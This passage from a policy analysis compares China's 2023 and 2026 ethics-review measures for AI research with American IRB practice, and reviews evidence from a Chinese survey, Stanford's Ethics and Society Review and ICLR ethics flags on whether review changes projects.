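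That is somewhat too strong. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, thinks IRBs may still consider direct harm to people outside a study. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) gives the example of research on aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. An IRB may consider whether the study would stigmatise the families, but not whether politicians might use the results to put such families under surveillance, because that depends on a chain of later decisions.

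For AI, though, the more serious harms often come at the end of such a chain. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) concludes that most IRBs would read the rule as stopping them from protecting groups against profiling or entrenched bias. IRBs may count the benefits society hopes to gain from the research, but not the matching risks. Many AI projects get even less scrutiny, since work on public posts or de-identified medical records is often exempt.

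China did not copy the American rule that IRBs must ignore social harm. Article 2 of the 2023 Measures includes harm to society in the scope of review. The 2026 AI Measures go further, nearly reversing the American rule, by requiring applicants to assess the potential ethical risks of the system's expected use. Arguments against the medical model that rely on this rule therefore don't apply to Chinese ethics committees.

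The Chinese rules answer the complaint about scope by letting committees consider social harm, but they also give committees the harder task of predicting it, which they may not do well. SACHRP kept IRBs away from remote effects partly because such effects are speculative. A Chinese committee has no such boundary, so seven people may have to forecast how a recommender system will affect public order. *Beyond Research Ethics*, a paper on neuroscience and computing, points out that panel members judge from what they already know, and some consequences may not be known to anyone yet.

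### Is the public-opinion item about political control?

The re-review list includes systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness. This item can look more like a tool for protecting the state than people. In introducing its translation of the August 2025 draft, CSET wrote that committees were to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

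The item's wording gives this reading some support. The item applies according to what a system can do, whether or not anyone is harmed, so a recommender that helped residents organise against a polluting factory could qualify as easily as one that spread false cures. It also resembles the test for filing with the internet regulator, which, as 解 and colleagues explain, also obliges providers of recommendation algorithms to carry out a security assessment. The officials who drafted the list seem to have borrowed a concern from internet regulation, while the rest of the list deals with bodies, minds and physical safety.

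There is still a good ethical reason to review such systems. *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools to population health* recalls a researcher at a British university who designed software that a consulting firm used to take the personal data of millions of social media users without their consent, for political advertising. An ethics committee in any country might want to review such software. CSET's summary of the 2023 Measures describes the item as covering models that can "manipulate" public opinion, which suggests that it targets this kind of abuse. But the Chinese text uses words meaning "mobilise" and "guide", which do not imply deceit, so the item is broader than the summary makes it sound.

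The review criteria also weaken the political reading, since none of the six in the 2026 AI Measures mentions political content. When the government announced its pilot programme in May 2026, Xinhua named two harms to users, algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, as the risks that prompted it.

Political control probably explains why this item is on the list, but it describes the whole review system poorly. Article 26 fits that judgement because it may send many of these systems back to the internet regulator, which already has stronger means of controlling them. A record of panels rejecting projects for political reasons would weaken the judgement, but outsiders would struggle to find one. The 2023 Measures call for openness about the review system and its procedures but do not require committees to publish their decisions.

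### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whom review protects. Volunteers who test a companion chatbot can read a consent form and refuse, but their consent does not protect the people who use it a year later. Supporters of the medical model want the committee to consider these users, while critics doubt that experts can represent people they have never met. SACHRP recommended forums where the US government could discuss the interests of groups that AI research is likely to affect. It pointed out that Native American tribes can adapt federal research rules to their own communities because the law recognises their sovereignty, but other groups have no such standing. An article on publicity and education in the 2026 AI Measures encourages public participation, but the Measures give the public no part in the review itself.

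The views also differ on whether an in-house committee can be independent. The 2026 AI Measures require "effective measures" to secure its independence but don't name any, and the organisation under review provides the committee's staff, office and money. Zhou and colleagues argue that companies should take ethics seriously because an unethical project can delay their research, raise their costs or even bankrupt them. This argument holds when the harm comes back to the company, but it is much less reassuring when the harm falls on someone else, such as a delivery rider whose schedule an algorithm sets. Friesen and colleagues wanted boards to have clear authority, which Chinese committees have, and to decide openly. Service centres may be more independent, although they too work on commission from the organisations they review.

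Another question is whether one approval can cover a system that keeps changing. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, call review before a project starts "often inadequate" for AI because many problems appear only during development and use. Medical committees already review changes when investigators submit protocol amendments, and Chinese committees must check approved projects again. Geopolitechs compares this arrangement to the "dynamic regulation" of drugs. But a drug usually keeps the same formula between checks, while a chatbot updated weekly would change about 26 times between six-monthly reviews. The committee would learn of a risky change before the next review only if the project leader noticed and reported it.

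*人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) (Science and Technology Ethics in the Age of AI), a newspaper article about the 2025 draft, is more optimistic. It argues that the rules build ethics into every stage of a system's life, partly because developers must keep logs that show where a fault arose. Logs help investigators after a failure, but someone still has to review them before one happens. Aucouturier and Grinbaum would put AI ethicists on the committee and keep them in contact with the project team. They admit that this could overburden committees that lack money and expertise, which is an argument for Zhao's shorter list of projects.

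The views also differ on what ethics review adds to filing. Zhou and colleagues wrote that AI lacked ethical rules and gave unfair pricing as an example, yet the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms already banned unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits. Those provisions also require providers to let users switch off personalised recommendations. For a recommender that must file anyway, ethics review mainly moves the questions to an earlier stage, when the team can still redesign the product. It adds more for systems that may never have to file, such as an industrial robot or a program that reads scans inside one hospital.

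## What is known about review in practice

Supporters and critics of the medical model agree that many Chinese organisations review projects badly or not at all, but they have mostly argued from experience. The best figures come from a survey that Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026) report in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Building Innovating Organisations' Capacity to Govern Science and Technology Ethics), which found ethics committees in every medical institution surveyed but in fewer than one in five companies. There is less evidence on whether review changes AI projects, and it comes from outside China.

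### Who has a committee

The China National Center for Biotechnology Development ran the survey online from May to July 2024, five to eight months after the 2023 Measures took effect. It approached organisations that had carried out national research projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016. At each one, someone in charge of ethics filled in one questionnaire. Of the 386 replies, 313 remained after the removal of duplicates and organisations outside fields such as medicine, life sciences or AI.

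| Type of organisation | Surveyed | Has an ethics committee | Committee has at least seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 76 (77%) |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 47 (65%) |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 4 (4%) |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee large enough to meet the 2023 Measures. A valid meeting requires five members, so a committee of four could never hold one. Biomedical specialists were common, as expected in this sample, but committees at universities, research institutes and companies all had too few ethicists, lawyers and sociologists.

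The rules required a committee only at companies doing sensitive research. The published results do not separate those companies from the rest, so the 19.1% is not a compliance rate.

The rate is also not specific to AI companies. Every organisation in the sample had worked on a national biomedical project, and the results do not list those working on AI separately. The rate among AI companies may well be lower, because companies that run drug trials have dealt with ethics committees for years, while a chatbot company may never have done so. The largest AI companies could be an exception, since they have more money and attract more public attention.

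The answers are also self-reported, and some seem overstated. Of the 89 companies, 84 said they actively assessed the risks of their research, and 67 said they had a system for monitoring ethical risks. Yet only 47 had any internal rules on research ethics, and these mostly covered procedures for experiments on people or animals. At least 20 companies therefore claimed to monitor ethical risks but had no ethics rules. They may have counted ordinary project management as monitoring. The figures on committees are more trustworthy, because a company can more easily tell whether it has a committee than whether it monitors risks.

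Over 30% of the companies had never held ethics training. Organisations of all types that did train people relied on lectures and official documents, with little practice in reviewing cases. Some organisations the researchers visited said they lacked qualified reviewers and that standards varied. These findings support Zhou and colleagues' case for regional committees and more detailed guidance, as well as the decision to set up service centres. They also support Zhao's case for fewer reviews, since requiring more reviews from committees that barely function would mostly produce paperwork.

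### What companies' own committees reveal

Some Western AI companies had review bodies before China's general rule. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists the Ethics Review Program at Microsoft Research, set up in 2013, and Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, set up in 2019. These examples show that a technology company can run such a body, but not how often the body has changed a project.

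Even the number of ethics committees at Chinese AI companies is uncertain. Lawyers at Han Kun saw a good number being set up in 2023, while Zhou and colleagues thought a year later that most companies had none. Neither group gave a count. A useful company account would include the number of projects its committee had reviewed, the number it had refused or changed, and whether managers had ever overruled it.

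### Does review change AI research?

The closest thing to a test of early review is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), set up in 2020 to consider the harms to society that American IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe how it worked in its first year.

Researchers who wanted a grant from a large AI institute at Stanford had to submit a statement of their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain which design decisions would reduce those risks. The institute first selected proposals on scientific merit, then passed them to the Ethics and Society Review panel. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and scored their concern from one to five, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying ones. It could clear a project, ask the researchers to respond or, as a last resort, advise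 against funding. The institute made the final decision but released no money until the review had ended.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

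Some of the resulting commitments were specific. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel feared that schools would use them to replace teachers. The panel also pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping students engaged might stop helping those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, and to test it with diverse groups of students. Another team, working on a sensor that detects stress at work, made a weaker commitment. The panel worried that employers would use the sensor to watch their staff. The team eventually promised to explain its privacy features in their papers, which employers would be free to ignore.

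Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the small grants and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 37% to 77% according to Stanford University's *Ethics Society Review* page.

Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name something concrete they had changed, including one who had refocused the project's main research question on privacy. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five thought the review had changed nothing. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected the data they concerned.

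Several things could have made the results look better than they were. The ESR's creators also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The evaluation had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review and no comparison group. A few participants had applied for the grant because it included an ethics review.

Later figures show that the programme grew. Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), written by people who ran the ESR, reports reviews of more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The response gives no newer figure for how many projects changed, so it doesn't show whether the programme worked better.

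It does describe one case in which the review had a lasting effect. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised, while writing its statement, that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

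Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn with later public versions of the same papers. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as a safety evaluation or the removal of details that identified people.

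The 17% and Stanford's 58% are closer than they appear, because Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the work itself, while Stanford surveyed researchers for their impressions. Four of Stanford's 16 interviewees (25%) could name a concrete change. The numbers are too small for a real comparison, but they suggest that the 58% overstates how much research changed.

Timing probably explains much of the poor result at ICLR. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments. Nishi and colleagues recommend an earlier review. Their study may miss some of the strongest effects, because authors who abandoned a project after a flag had no later paper to compare. But some of the 76 papers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the flag, which would make its effect look larger than it was.

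More worryingly, in the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. The team would therefore require authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Chinese ethics committees have stronger powers on paper, since they check approved projects again and can stop them. Neither American study can show whether a company's committee would stop a profitable product. The Stanford researchers were seeking outside funding, while a Chinese AI company often spends its own money.

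### How officials are putting the rules into effect

Local guidance gives some idea of what committees do from day to day. The guide that Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued in December 2024, in force since February 2025, makes AI a separate category that applies whether or not a project uses personal data or may create ethical risks. The category covers research and development, policy-making, standards, production, sales, purchasing and consumption. Read literally, the guide would require a review when an office in the city buys a chatbot subscription. The bureau is unlikely to have intended this, but the guide sets no clear limit on the category.

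The paperwork for ethics review has changed less than its scope. Chongqing's model application form covers the purpose of the research, its scientific basis, procedures, risks and value, and a doctor could use it unchanged for a drug trial. It has no section for training data or the workings of an algorithm, although the guide's review criteria cover both. The guide does include a question for applicants about any earlier ethics reviews of the project, which is close to the disclosure that Nishi and colleagues want from authors.

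Each organisation must also send the bureau a yearly form with the number of ordinary, simplified and emergency reviews, expert re-reviews, appeals, follow-ups, meetings and training sessions. The form has no line for refusals and does not separate AI from medicine, so even if Chongqing published the totals, they would not show how many AI projects its committees had examined or turned down.

MIIT's national pilot programme of May 2026 is still new. Xinhua reported that it would begin in provincial-level regions that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry. These regions are to write detailed review rules, help organisations form committees, explore service centres and improve how organisations report on ethics reviews. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the programme should also produce more than five standards and a database of ethics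 risk cases. Organisations could learn a good deal from the database if it includes projects that committees refused or changed.

On 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that MIIT was organising several cities to carry out AI ethics review. Neither Chengdu Business Daily's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) nor Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) names the cities or gives results. The statement came less than four months after the launch, so the lack of results is not yet a sign of failure.

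### Missing totals

Organisations use a national platform to record their committees and their activities on the re-review list, according to a November 2023 user manual by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China. The platform gives the government a means to count reviews, but no public totals are known for registered committees, expert re-reviews, refusals or penalties under the 2023 Measures.

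China's internet regulator discloses more about filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports the regulator's count of 748 generative AI services that completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, including 446 in 2025. Local regulators registered another 435 applications or functions that use models already on file.

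The test for filing resembles the public-opinion item on the re-review list, so some of the developers may also have needed expert re-review. This is more likely because all these filings came before the 2026 AI Measures widened the exemption. The figure of 748 is not a count of the re-reviews that should have taken place, since one project can lead to several services and some of the models may predate the rule. Without a figure for re-reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether provincial panels have examined hundreds of these systems or none.

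Penalties are just as hard to trace. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) notes in its digest *人工智能月刊* that the internet regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of its campaign against abuses in AI applications, but this figure does not show that anyone was punished for skipping an ethics review.

A count of refusals would help, but it would not settle whether review works. Stanford's panel supported all 41 projects in its first year, and some of them still changed. A better test would compare a team's original plan with the system it built, much as Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper. Chongqing's committees should already have some of the data for such a study, because their forms record each project's original application, decision and later follow-up.
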